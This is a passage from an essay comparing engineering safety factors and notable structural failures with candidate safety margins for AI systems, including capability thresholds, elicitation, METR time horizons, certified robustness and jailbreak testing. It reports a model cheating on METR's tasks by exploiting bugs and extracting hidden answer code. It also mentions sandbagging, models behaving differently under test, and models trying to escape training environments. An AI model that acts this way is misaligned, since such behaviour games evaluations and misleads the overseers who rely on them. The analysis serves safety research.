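*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962), published half a century before Doorn and Hansson's article, takes the opposite view. It describes the safety factor as a ratio that varies from one structure to the next, so that no single value has any engineering significance except as some kind of average. It treats the probability of failure as the only rational measure of safety. On this view, an engineer who demands a factor of 1.5 without explaining why has made an unstated judgement about probability, perhaps without realising it.

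Choosing a safety factor implies a judgement about the probability of failure. Suppose that raising a bridge's safety factor from 1.5 to 2 would cost €1 million, and a collapse would cost €500 million, including a value for the lives lost. If the engineers decline to raise it, they act as if the extra strength would lower the chance of a collapse by less than 1 in 500. This is true even if they say that some dangers have no probability, because they still had to choose a factor and could have chosen a larger one.

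Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, also find that such rules contain both value judgements and beliefs about probabilities. For example, the advice to stay three seconds behind the next car combines facts about reaction times and brakes with a view of how much delay is worth accepting. They warn that using a safety factor can lead people to claim more than the evidence supports. In an invented case, a chemical does not blind rats at 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the customary factor of 10 gives a safe dose for people of 0.4. A statistical analysis of the same experiments can't rule out harm at doses just above about 0.15, so anyone who relies on the factor accepts that extra risk without having to mention it.

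This is a good argument for explaining safety factors but a weaker one for replacing them, because a calculation includes only the dangers that someone has modelled. Structures built with a familiar factor have been exposed to every danger that occurred, including those nobody had identified. Clausen and Cantwell suggest that such factors can improve gradually as people respond to events, even if everyone later forgets the reasons for each change.

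Lowering the Eurocodes' factor for permanent loads from 1.35 to 1.19 could therefore be riskier than the calculation implies. By that calculation, the difference is unnecessary because a building's own weight varies little. But some of the extra strength may have covered floors built thicker than drawn, or small errors in the engineers' arithmetic. If so, the change would make buildings less safe even though their calculated β still met the target.

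The same argument limits what Doorn and Hansson can claim for safety factors. A record of safe buildings supports a factor only for similar buildings, and engineers already have the best data on loads and strengths for those. A structure made of an entirely new material has no such record, so an engineer who gives it a factor of 1.5 or 3 is guessing as much as one who states a probability. Safety factors and probabilities therefore complement each other mostly for familiar structures, and less for unfamiliar ones, where dangers without a known probability are the greatest worry.

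### Why ciphers have no reliability index

Cipher designers can calculate some probabilities, such as Daemen and Rijmen's bound of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ for any four-round trail through Rijndael. But these probabilities only measure how well a known attack works, not how likely someone is to find a better one.

The record of attacks on AES-128 can't give a credible β. The calculation would treat the cipher's ten rounds as the strength and the number of rounds attacked as the load. The best clear shortcut attack covered six rounds in 1999 and seven in every year from 2000 to 2026. These 28 yearly values have a mean of about 6.96 and a standard deviation of about 0.19, so β would be about 16 and the probability of a break less than 1 in 10⁵⁷. But the values aren't independent tests of the cipher, because a published attack stays available and the record can't fall from one year to the next. The long run of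 sevens mostly shows that nobody has published a new idea that reaches eight.

The formula for β also assumes that load and strength are independent, which is not true for ciphers. A storm doesn't become stronger because a building is strong, but attackers adapt to the cipher they are attacking. Vrouwenvelder leaves vandalism and terrorist attacks out of his account of structural reliability because he considers them extremely difficult to model. The attacker, he says, generally aims to produce a load greater than the structure's resistance. Cryptanalysts have the same aim. They study a design until they find its weakest point, and they put more effort into the ciphers that matter most.

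A failure rate for ciphers is also hard to define. For beams, a failure rate of 2 in 10,000 means that about two of every 10,000 such beams will fail. Every copy of AES-128 is the same function, so a mathematical break would affect all of them at once. One could count different ciphers instead, but FEAL and AES have too little in common for the failure of one to be strong evidence about the other.

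A cryptographer can still state a degree of belief, as Vrouwenvelder does for structures. But an engineer's estimate has to fit thousands of strength tests and decades of weather records. If one cryptographer put the chance of a practical attack on AES-128 by 2076 at 1 percent and another at 20 percent, no existing measurement could show which was closer.

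## Structural failures that extra strength does not prevent

Several well-known disasters began with something engineers had left out of their calculations or got wrong, even though the structures had, or were supposed to have, an ordinary safety factor.

### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and fell four months later in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its designers had allowed for much stronger winds but treated the wind as a steady sideways push. Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff, who investigated the collapse for the US government, concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers of such bridges usually considered.

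The wind destroyed the bridge by making its deck twist. The deck was unusually narrow, shallow and flexible. As it twisted, it met the air at a different angle, which changed the forces on it so that they pushed in time with the motion. Engineers call this *flutter*. Friction normally makes an oscillation die away, but above a certain wind speed a fluttering deck gains more energy from the wind with each twist than it loses to friction.

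Extra strength does little against an oscillation that keeps growing. Suppose a deck twists 12 times a minute and each twist is 5 percent larger than the last. A deck that could survive twice as much twisting would last only about 14 more twists (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 2), or a little over a minute. On the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, the growth levelled off, and the deck twisted for about an hour before it broke. Still, the designers couldn't have found a safe strength by multiplying the steady wind load by 1.5, or by 3, because the deck's shape and stiffness mattered more. Similarly, a larger prime number would not have protected SIKE. The engineers of the replacement bridge tested models in a wind tunnel and gave it a wider deck with a deep, open truss that lets the wind through.

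The designers did not include flutter in their calculations, although wind had wrecked several lighter suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. The investigators wrote that nobody had realised the same forces could affect such a large bridge. Björnsson (2015), in *Holistic approach in engineering design*, reviews a 1952 collection of about 140 failures of iron and steel bridges, a number of which involved this kind of instability. The failure mode was already on record, but the designers did not know of it, and studying old collapses would have helped them more than a larger safety factor.

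### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 56 people on board. The cause was metal fatigue. The cabin stretched on each climb, as the outside air pressure fell, and relaxed on each descent, until cracks spread from the edges of openings in the skin.

The Comet had a large margin against a single overload. British rules required the cabin to hold twice its working pressure, and de Havilland designed it to hold two and a half times. But the pressure a cabin can survive once is a poor predictor of how many times it can survive a lower pressure.

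De Havilland had also tested for fatigue, with reassuring results. A test section of the cabin survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure, while the two planes broke up after about 1,290 and 900 flights. The official inquiry under Lord Cohen learned that engineers had earlier pumped the same test section up to twice the working pressure, to prove its strength. This had made it more resistant to fatigue:

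1. The high pressure permanently stretched the metal at the most heavily stressed points, such as the corners of the windows.
2. The metal around these points stretched only temporarily. When the engineers released the pressure, it sprang back and squeezed the stretched points.
3. In later cycles, the pressure first had to overcome this squeeze, so the points were under less tension than in a plane that had never had such a test. Cracks took longer to form and grow.

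Investigators then put a Comet that had been in airline service into a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin. The cabin failed after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including the plane's actual flights. Fatigue life varies considerably between specimens, so the earlier test probably doesn't account for the whole difference. But anyone who relied on de Havilland's result would have overestimated the life of the first plane by a factor of about 14.

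A thicker skin would have helped by lowering the stress. If fatigue life falls with the fifth power of stress, a skin 20 percent thicker lasts about 2.5 times as long (1.2⁵), which is far too little to make up for a fourteenfold error. De Havilland's engineers knew about fatigue and looked for it, but they made the mistake of measuring it on a specimen that their test of the other margin had altered.

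### American Airlines 587

On 12 November 2001, an Airbus A300-600 lost its tail fin shortly after taking off from New York. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), concludes that the fin was as strong as its design and certification required.

The plane had flown into the turbulent wake of another airliner. The first officer responded by pushing the rudder pedals alternately left and right, which moved the rudder five times in about seven seconds before the fin broke off. In the NTSB's simulation, the wake alone produced a *sideslip*, the angle at which the air meets a plane from the side, of less than 2.5 degrees. With the pedal movements, it reached between 10 and 12.5 degrees.

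The design rule for rudder manoeuvres covered only a single push of the pedal. Engineers had to assume that a pilot suddenly applied full rudder, let the plane settle into a steady sideslip, and then returned the rudder to the centre. A plane typically swings to 1.5 or 1.6 times the steady sideslip angle before it settles. While the pilot holds the pedal, the load from the rudder partly cancels the load from the sideslip. If he reverses the pedal at the end of the swing, the two loads add together and the plane swings back the other way.

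An Airbus specialist testified that a full movement one way and then the other would produce loads only "a little bit higher" than the rule required. An FAA engineer explained that repeated reversals at the right frequency could make the plane swing further and further until it was overloaded.

The table compares the bending load at the base of the fin with the limit load, the largest load the designers expected. The test figure comes from a structurally identical fin that Airbus broke in 1986.

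| | Bending load, million newton-metres | Multiple of limit load |
|---|---|---|
| Limit load | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Ultimate load | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| Test fin when it broke | 1.68 | 1.95 |
| Flight 587 when its fin broke | 1.58 to 1.84 | 1.83 to 2.14 |

This was a larger load of a known kind. Airbus had calculated the right quantity and knew fairly precisely when and how the fin would break. The rule had left out something a pilot might do. Pilots were mistaken about what the designers had allowed for. An FAA handbook told them that below a certain speed, no combination of control movements should overload the plane. American Airlines' head of technical flight operations said most of the company's pilots believed this protected them even if they pushed the pedals right, left and right again.

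An earlier flight could have corrected both mistakes. In 1997, American Airlines flight 903, another A300-600, exceeded its certified loads, and the fin held. The fin had hidden damage, some of which inspectors missed in 2002. When the NTSB later loaded two of its fittings until they broke, both held nearly twice the limit load or more. The fin's spare strength had saved the plane, but it also made the event easier to dismiss. At the hearing on flight 587, the FAA engineer testified that no evidence since 1953 had suggested the design loads for tail fins were inadequate. The FAA later acknowledged that pedal reversals had taken several planes beyond their limit load and sometimes their ultimate load.

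The FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022) added rudder reversals to the loads in the design rules, 21 years after the crash, but kept the safety factor of 1.5. According to the FAA's accompanying guidance, *Rudder Control Reversal Conditions* (2022), airliners with powered rudders must withstand at least three full reversals. The 2018 proposal for the rule, also titled *Yaw Maneuver Conditions*, treated the resulting loads as ultimate loads, with no additional safety factor. This seems sensible, because a pilot who kept reversing the rudder could eventually exceed any strength the designers chose.

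### The I-35W bridge

The I-35W highway bridge over the Mississippi in Minneapolis opened in 1967 and collapsed on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. Its main part was a truss, a frame of straight steel members joined by flat steel pieces called gusset plates. NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008) traces the collapse to a gross error by the engineering firm that designed it. Twenty-four of the plates, each half an inch thick, provided only about half the resistance that the design loads required.

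Neither the state nor the firm's successor could find the final calculations for these plates. A former employee had kept some sheets from the preliminary design, which included the forces along the top and bottom of the truss but not those from its diagonal members. After the collapse, government engineers found the error with a basic method consistent with the one the firm had used for other plates on the bridge. They found no significant mistakes in the rest of the truss design.

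The bridge stood for forty years partly because the design rules kept the stress in the steel well below the level at which steel yields. Suppose a plate should be able to carry 1.8 times its design load, but a mistake halves its capacity to 0.9 times. The plate holds and nobody notices the mistake while the load is 60 percent of the design load. It fails when renovations and traffic raise the load to 80 percent and a construction crew adds another 15.

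The load on the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis also grew over time. Workers thickened the deck in 1977 and added new barriers in 1998. Average daily traffic rose from 60,600 vehicles in 1976 to 141,000 in 2004. On the day of the collapse, a construction crew had put equipment, sand and gravel near the end of the centre span where the truss first gave way.

The margin had compensated for the error for a while, but it also removed the most obvious sign of it. Engineers who calculated how much traffic a bridge could carry generally left out the gusset plates, and inspectors paid too little attention to plates that had bowed. They had studied the bridge's fatigue cracks in detail, but the NTSB ruled these out as a cause of the collapse. So forty years without a collapse was much weaker evidence of safety for the plates than for the members that engineers had checked.

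### What surveys find about human error

Gross errors like this one are common among structures that fail. Matousek and Schneider published one of the largest surveys at ETH Zurich in 1976. According to Björnsson, they studied 800 failures between 1960 and 1976, 94 percent of them in Europe. Half of the structures were buildings and 7 percent were bridges. About half of the information came from insurance files, 39 percent from published literature, and the rest from sources such as newspapers.

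Björnsson cites this survey as support for the view that human error is the main cause of structural failure. The engineer Kaminetzky went further, arguing that every structural failure was in some way linked to human error. But the share of failures attributed to error depends heavily on how investigators classify causes. For example, a 1976 survey of 143 bridge failures attributed 66 to water, mostly floods that washed away the ground under the foundations. One investigator might call such a collapse a natural disaster, while another might blame the designer for making the foundations too shallow.

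Surveys also miss many failures. Owners may keep quiet because they fear lawsuits, and near misses rarely get into the records. The number of cases can also depend on which sources researchers use. In one survey, researchers counted 503 American bridge failures between 1989 and 2000, but they estimated that they would have found only 65 with the sources they had used for earlier surveys.

When errors cause a high share of failures, the reason may be that safety factors prevent most of the others. Suppose that without any margin, 1,000 of a million structures would fail because of ordinary variation in load and strength, and another 10 because of gross errors. If a safety factor prevents 999 of the first group and none of the second, errors cause 10 of the remaining 11 failures, or 91 percent. A survey of failures would not include the 999 that the factor prevented.

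Failures seem rare enough for this explanation to be plausible. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, reports that structural failures killed an average of 14 people a year in Britain in the early 1970s, about half of them during construction. Car travel was about 28,000 times as deadly per hour of exposure.

Some safety researchers also object to stopping an investigation at "human error". They treat errors as symptoms of a badly arranged system and ask why people made them and why nobody noticed. The crash of flight 587 and the Minneapolis bridge collapse both support this view. The flight's first officer had a habit of overreacting to turbulence, but he had also taken a course that encouraged pilots to use the rudder after turbulence upset the aircraft. The bridge's designers made a mistake, but the firm's quality control and the state and federal reviews all failed to catch it. Blaming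 one pilot or one engineer would have left those weaknesses in place.

### Alternative load paths

Engineers can design a structure to survive the loss of a part without knowing what will cause that loss. British rules began to require this after the partial collapse of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in east London. On 16 May 1968, a gas explosion on the 18th floor blew out the wall panels that supported the floors above. Those floors fell and brought down the corner of the building below them. Four people died. The official inquiry under Hugh Griffiths found that the explosion had not been unusually violent, but nothing else could carry the load once the panels had gone.

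British rules from 1970 gave designers of buildings with five or more storeys a choice. They could show that the building would stay up if it lost any one of its main supports, with only limited local damage. Or they could make that support strong enough to resist a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square metre, a figure based on gas explosions. The second option was an ordinary strength requirement for one danger. The first also covered the loss of a single support to other causes, such as trucks, corrosion or missing bolts.

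Alternative load paths also make spare strength more useful. Suppose four columns each carry 100 units and can carry 150. If one column fails and the other three share its load equally, each carries about 133 and the floor stays up. If a second column fails, the remaining two would each have to carry 200, so they fail too. If the structure has no way of transferring the load, the floor falls after the first loss, however strong the other columns are.

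The truss of the I-35W bridge had no alternative path for its load. The NTSB (2008) concluded that once the plates at one pair of joints failed, nothing could have prevented the whole truss from collapsing.

Several supports do not prevent failure if one load can break them all. Six main fittings held the fin of flight 587 to the fuselage. When the right rear fitting broke, the others followed almost at once. They were already under the same extreme load, and then they had to carry the broken fitting's share as well.

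### Damage tolerance and inspection

In *damage-tolerant* design, engineers assume that a structure already has cracks or will develop them. They calculate how fast a crack could grow and schedule inspections to find it before it becomes dangerous. US rules have required this approach for new airliners since 1978, unless it is impractical for a particular part.

Suppose a crack becomes visible to inspectors after 6,000 flights and dangerous after 24,000. If they inspect the part every 6,000 flights, they have about three chances to find the crack. The inspections could reveal it even if the engineers had misjudged its cause. De Havilland's engineers, by contrast, relied on a prediction of how long the cabin would last.

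Inspection works only for failures that develop slowly and leave visible signs. Thoft-Christensen recommends that structures give ample warning before they fail, where possible, and that engineers use larger margins for parts that would snap suddenly than for parts that would bend first. Inspection could not have saved flight 587, because the broken fittings on its fin showed no fatigue or earlier damage and the fin broke within seconds.

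### Independent checks and common causes

Several checks provide much less protection if the same thing can defeat them all. If three inspections each miss 10 percent of dangerous cracks and the misses are independent, 0.1 percent of those cracks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) will get past all three.

Now suppose that 5 percent of cracks form behind a bracket where none of the inspectors can see them. Each inspection still misses 10 percent of all cracks, so it must miss about 5.3 percent of the visible ones (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10). The chance that all three inspections miss a crack is then

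0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5 percent. This is fifty times the first figure, although each inspection is exactly as good as before. A fourth inspection of the same kind would barely help, because it would also miss every crack behind the bracket. Removing the bracket once, or using an instrument that can detect cracks through it, would help far more.

The checks on the Minneapolis bridge shared a weakness, which was an assumption about which parts needed checking. The design firm, the state and federal reviewers, the engineers who calculated the bridge's capacity and the inspectors had several opportunities to catch the mistake, but nearly all of them paid too little attention to gusset plates. If engineers assume that joints are stronger than the members they connect, having more engineers check the members won't reveal a weak joint.

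A check is more independent if a second engineer starts again from the loads and the finished drawings, and does her own calculations before seeing the first engineer's. She checks every part whose failure could bring down the structure, including parts that people usually take for granted. She may still have the same training and use the same software as the first engineer, so a physical test or an inspector from another field may add more than a third calculation would.

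In January 2008, while still investigating, the NTSB recommended that owners of steel truss bridges without alternative load paths calculate the strength of every structural part, including gusset plates, before making changes that could significantly increase the stress. Its final report also describes deficient gusset plates on other bridges in Minnesota and Ohio.

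## What a safety margin for an AI system could be measured in

Engineers could have checked the gusset plates in Minneapolis because they knew what to measure: the load on each plate and the load at which it would fail. Developers who want to give an AI system a margin likewise need an ordered scale, a known or estimated point of failure on it, and a setting they can place beyond that point. At least four scales are candidates, and developers have already tried to use three.

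### Distance below a capability threshold

A large language model generally becomes more capable when its developer trains it with more computing power (*compute*). Several developers have named *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon needs more protection against misuse and theft than a weaker model. If a developer keeps its models well below a threshold until the safeguards are ready, the gap between the models' abilities and the threshold is a kind of margin.

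Anthropic (2023) quantified this distance in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It planned to test a model each time the model's *effective compute* had grown fourfold, and aimed to design the tests to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the level of real concern.

If the danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, the warning should come at 100. In the worst case, a model shows no warning signs when tested at 99 units, and the next test comes at four times that, 396. The warning is then late, but the model is still below 600 by a factor of about 1.5, which happens to be the safety factor of an airliner's wing. Anthropic wanted this remaining margin so that training could continue while the tests ran.

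Effective compute is roughly the compute a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model without any improvements in technique. If a new technique halves the compute needed for the same result, 50 units of actual compute count as 100. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as *cross-entropy loss*, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

This scheme had an ordered scale and a setting, since a developer can stop training at any point. Its weakness was the 600, the point of failure. Engineers know where a beam breaks because they have broken others like it, but nobody had trained a model that was known to be dangerous in the relevant way, so Anthropic had to guess from tests on weaker models where the danger would begin.

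Anthropic's policy specified the sixfold buffer for about a year. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It couldn't predict a buffer confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic removed the number in October 2024, explaining in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. It kept the fourfold testing interval but no longer had a specified buffer size to compare it with.

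The July 2026 version of the policy describes its thresholds in words. Anthropic will consider one of them met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automating research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double the pace would have to bring an 81-fold increase.

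Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a model that greatly speeds up research doesn't cross the threshold if something else slows progress enough to keep the overall pace constant. A chip shortage could therefore keep a model below the threshold even if the model itself stayed the same.

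Anthropic has also narrowed its 2023 commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It now firmly commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors, because it fears that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. Adding rounds to a cipher makes it slower, but an AI developer that stops early may fall behind its competitors and lose its influence over what they do.

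Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions a "safety buffer" but gives no size for it. The company defines *critical capability levels* and sets *alert thresholds* below them, which should flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or move the alert thresholds. It may also move a threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Moving the threshold is sensible if the first alert came too early. But when neither the alert threshold nor the critical level has a number, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has corrected a mistake or relaxed its standard.

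OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026, defines two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI has taken precautions before it was sure that a model had reached a level, rather than keeping a fixed distance from it. In June 2025, for example, it announced stronger safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology.

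In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same idea to the higher level, Critical. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, its then-unreleased model. One way for a model to reach this level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Its *Path to Astra*, published 25 days later, concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

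A developer who takes precautions whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold is using its own uncertainty as the safety margin. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some scale, and tests put a model at 80, with a plausible range of 60 to 105. The developer then treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Worse tests give a wider range, so the precautions start earlier, as they should with a safety margin. But this depends on the developer being honest about how wide the range is.

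The warning also comes only after the developer has trained the model. Astra seems to have had the capability already when OpenAI announced that it might, and OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The precaution gave OpenAI time to secure a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic's buffer was meant to warn developers before anyone trained one.

OpenAI has since proposed a numerical scale. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They suggest basing the limits on *perplexity* and other tests. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely continuations of a text. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy loss,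 so it is nearly the same measurement that Anthropic planned to use in 2023.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values, partly because models divide text into different pieces. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, but the first divides it into 1,000 pieces and the second into 1,500. If the first has a perplexity of 20, the second has 20^(1000/1500), or about 7.4, although neither predicts the passage better. Laboratories could solve this by agreeing to calculate perplexity per character. Pachocki's other concern, that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, is harder to fix. A model could become much more capable without its perplexity changing.

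### Ability that testing fails to draw out

A model may be able to do more than it did in a test, because someone else might get better results by wording the request differently, giving the model tools or training it further. Testers call the attempt to bring out a model's full ability *elicitation*. The ability they measure is a lower limit on the real one, so the real distance from a threshold can be no larger than the measured distance. Similarly, the margin of AES-128 can be no larger than its three unbroken rounds.

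Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as dangerous if it could do certain things after further work that cost less than 1 percent of what its training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the allowance was $1 million. Anthropic included this allowance partly because thieves could modify a stolen model as they liked. It expected that 1 percent would almost certainly be enough to undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

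However, the 1 percent measures spending, and the same spending can add very different amounts of ability. A cheap technique called *best-of-N* lets a model attempt a task several times and keeps the best attempt. If the attempts are independent and someone can recognise a success, ten attempts have these effects:

| Success rate with one attempt | Success rate with ten attempts | Increase |
|---|---|---|
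| 20% | 89% | 4.5 times |
| 1% | 10% | nearly 10 times |
| 0% | 0% | none |

No single allowance would correct all three rows. The table also understates the problem, since testers who see no successes in 50 attempts can't tell whether the true rate is 1 percent or zero. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N and *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It believed the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

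The gap can also grow after a test, because people invent better techniques for using the same model. For this reason, Anthropic originally planned to repeat its tests every three months. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had forced its teams to prioritize frequency over quality. In the same revision it replaced the 1 percent with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from adversaries.

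Google DeepMind assumes that outsiders may try much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, so it concludes that its tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for the ability to speed up AI research. It doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into this than Google does, so it may judge that ability partly by its own progress.

These policies mostly assume that a model performs as well as it can with whatever help it gets. But a model might underperform intentionally, which OpenAI calls *sandbagging* and lists among its research topics, or behave differently because it recognises a test. The allowance for untapped ability therefore corrects the distance below a threshold, and nobody knows how large the correction should be.

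### Three time horizons for one model

The distance can be unclear even when the scale has familiar units. METR, a nonprofit research group, measures a model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, so a model with a ten-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for ten hours.

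In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task prohibited. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways, and the last column of the table compares the results with an invented threshold of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

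| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Compared with a 160-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | below by a factor of 14 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | below by a factor of 2.3 |
| As success | over 270 hours | – | above by a factor of at least 1.7 |

If horizons doubled every four months, the developer would have about 15 months left under the first estimate and less than five under the second. Under the third, the model has already crossed the threshold.

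None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The confidence interval then reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

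METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

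Other margins have also depended on how things were counted, but much less. The largest of the PW-9 fighter's three possible safety factors was 1.5 times the smallest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. To allow for a difference that large in the example, a developer would have to stop when its lowest estimate was still under seven hours. That margin might still be too small for the next model, which could cheat more often or on different tasks.

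### Certified robustness

The third scale applies to classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as pictures into categories. An attacker can sometimes change a classifier's answer by altering a picture in ways people wouldn't notice. *Randomised smoothing* guarantees a distance within which no alteration can change the answer. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer.

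Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and *p*₂ the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every picture within this distance of the original:

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Φ⁻¹ reverses the function Φ from the reliability index. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5, *p*₁ is 0.99 and *p*₂ is 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) is 2.33, Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) is −2.33, and the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

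The formula assumes the worst possible attack. Moving the picture by a distance *r* shifts the cloud of noisy copies by *r*/σ standard deviations, and the worst attack shifts it straight towards the region where the classifier gives the runner-up's answer. The winner's share then falls to Φ(2.33 − *r*/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(−2.33 + *r*/σ). At a distance of 1.16, the shift is 2.33 standard deviations and both shares are one half. At any shorter distance, the winner is ahead.

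This meets all three requirements. The scale is distance, the point of failure is at least 1.16 away, and designers can try to move it further away by adding noise. Better attacks can't reduce a proven radius the way they can reduce the number of unbroken rounds in a cipher. Designers have to estimate *p*₁ by sampling. If 688 noisy copies all get the same answer, designers can be 99.9 percent confident that *p*₁ is at least 0.99.

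Adding noise also hides more of the picture, which can shrink the radius. If designers doubled σ to 1 and this lowered *p*₁ to 0.85 and raised *p*₂ to 0.15, the radius would fall to about 1.04.

The guarantee also covers less than it may seem to. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1, which is inside the radius. Making the whole picture lighter by 0.01 gives a distance of about 3.9, more than three times the radius. The proof therefore doesn't cover the lighter picture, even though hardly anyone would see the difference and the classifier may well get it right.

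Text has no equally natural distance. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning the same. A developer could certify that a language model is robust to replacing a few words, but people who misuse models are not limited to such small changes.

Most importantly for alignment, the radius measures how stable an answer is, whether or not the answer is correct. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign in 99 percent of noisy copies, the mistake has a radius of 1.16, the same as a correct answer given that often. An AI system that consistently pursued the wrong aim would be robust in this sense.

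### Hours needed to defeat a safeguard

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block dangerous answers. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting past these safeguards, and the time experts need to find one is a possible measure of the safeguards' strength. In 2023 Anthropic decided that before it released a model above its next threshold, world-class experts would have to try to get dangerous help from it and fail. It expected this testing to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each topic.

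A safety margin could be measured in the hours testers spend before they find a jailbreak. Hours form an ordered scale, testers sometimes find a jailbreak, and developers can try to increase the margin by adding filters. But a few dozen hours of testing provide little evidence. If testers find no jailbreak in 60 hours, and jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant rate, the testers can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below one per 20 hours (3/60). To show with the same confidence that it is below one per 1,000 hours, they need about 3,000 hours without finding one. Even at a rate of one per 1,000 hours, 10,000 people who each try for an hour after the release would find about ten jailbreaks.

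One jailbreak may be enough, because whoever finds it can share it. A safeguard that took an expert 1,000 hours to defeat may then take the next person a few minutes. Published attacks on ciphers also stay available, but a developer can often block a jailbreak without replacing the whole system. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends safeguards that are hard to get around "reliably, sustainably". If a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find and works for ten hours before the developer blocks it, the attackers have worked 100 hours for each hour of access. That ratio seems a more useful measure than the time taken to find the first jailbreak, though it depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak.

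The amount an expert can do in an hour also changes as tools improve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to break out of its closed training environments. If models can also search for jailbreaks, they could do 1,000 hours of human work in an afternoon. An AI model has already made a similar difference to attacks on the cipher LEA.

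Anthropic has a goal that partly avoids this problem. It wants its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. This comparison remains meaningful if both groups get better tools, but it ranks testers and doesn't measure how much effort the safeguards can withstand.

### Whether any of these scales measures alignment

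Distance below a threshold and the allowance for untapped ability concern what a model can do. Expert hours concern how hard the model is to misuse, and certified robustness concerns how much someone has to alter an input to change the model's answer. A model could do well on all four and still pursue aims its developers never intended.

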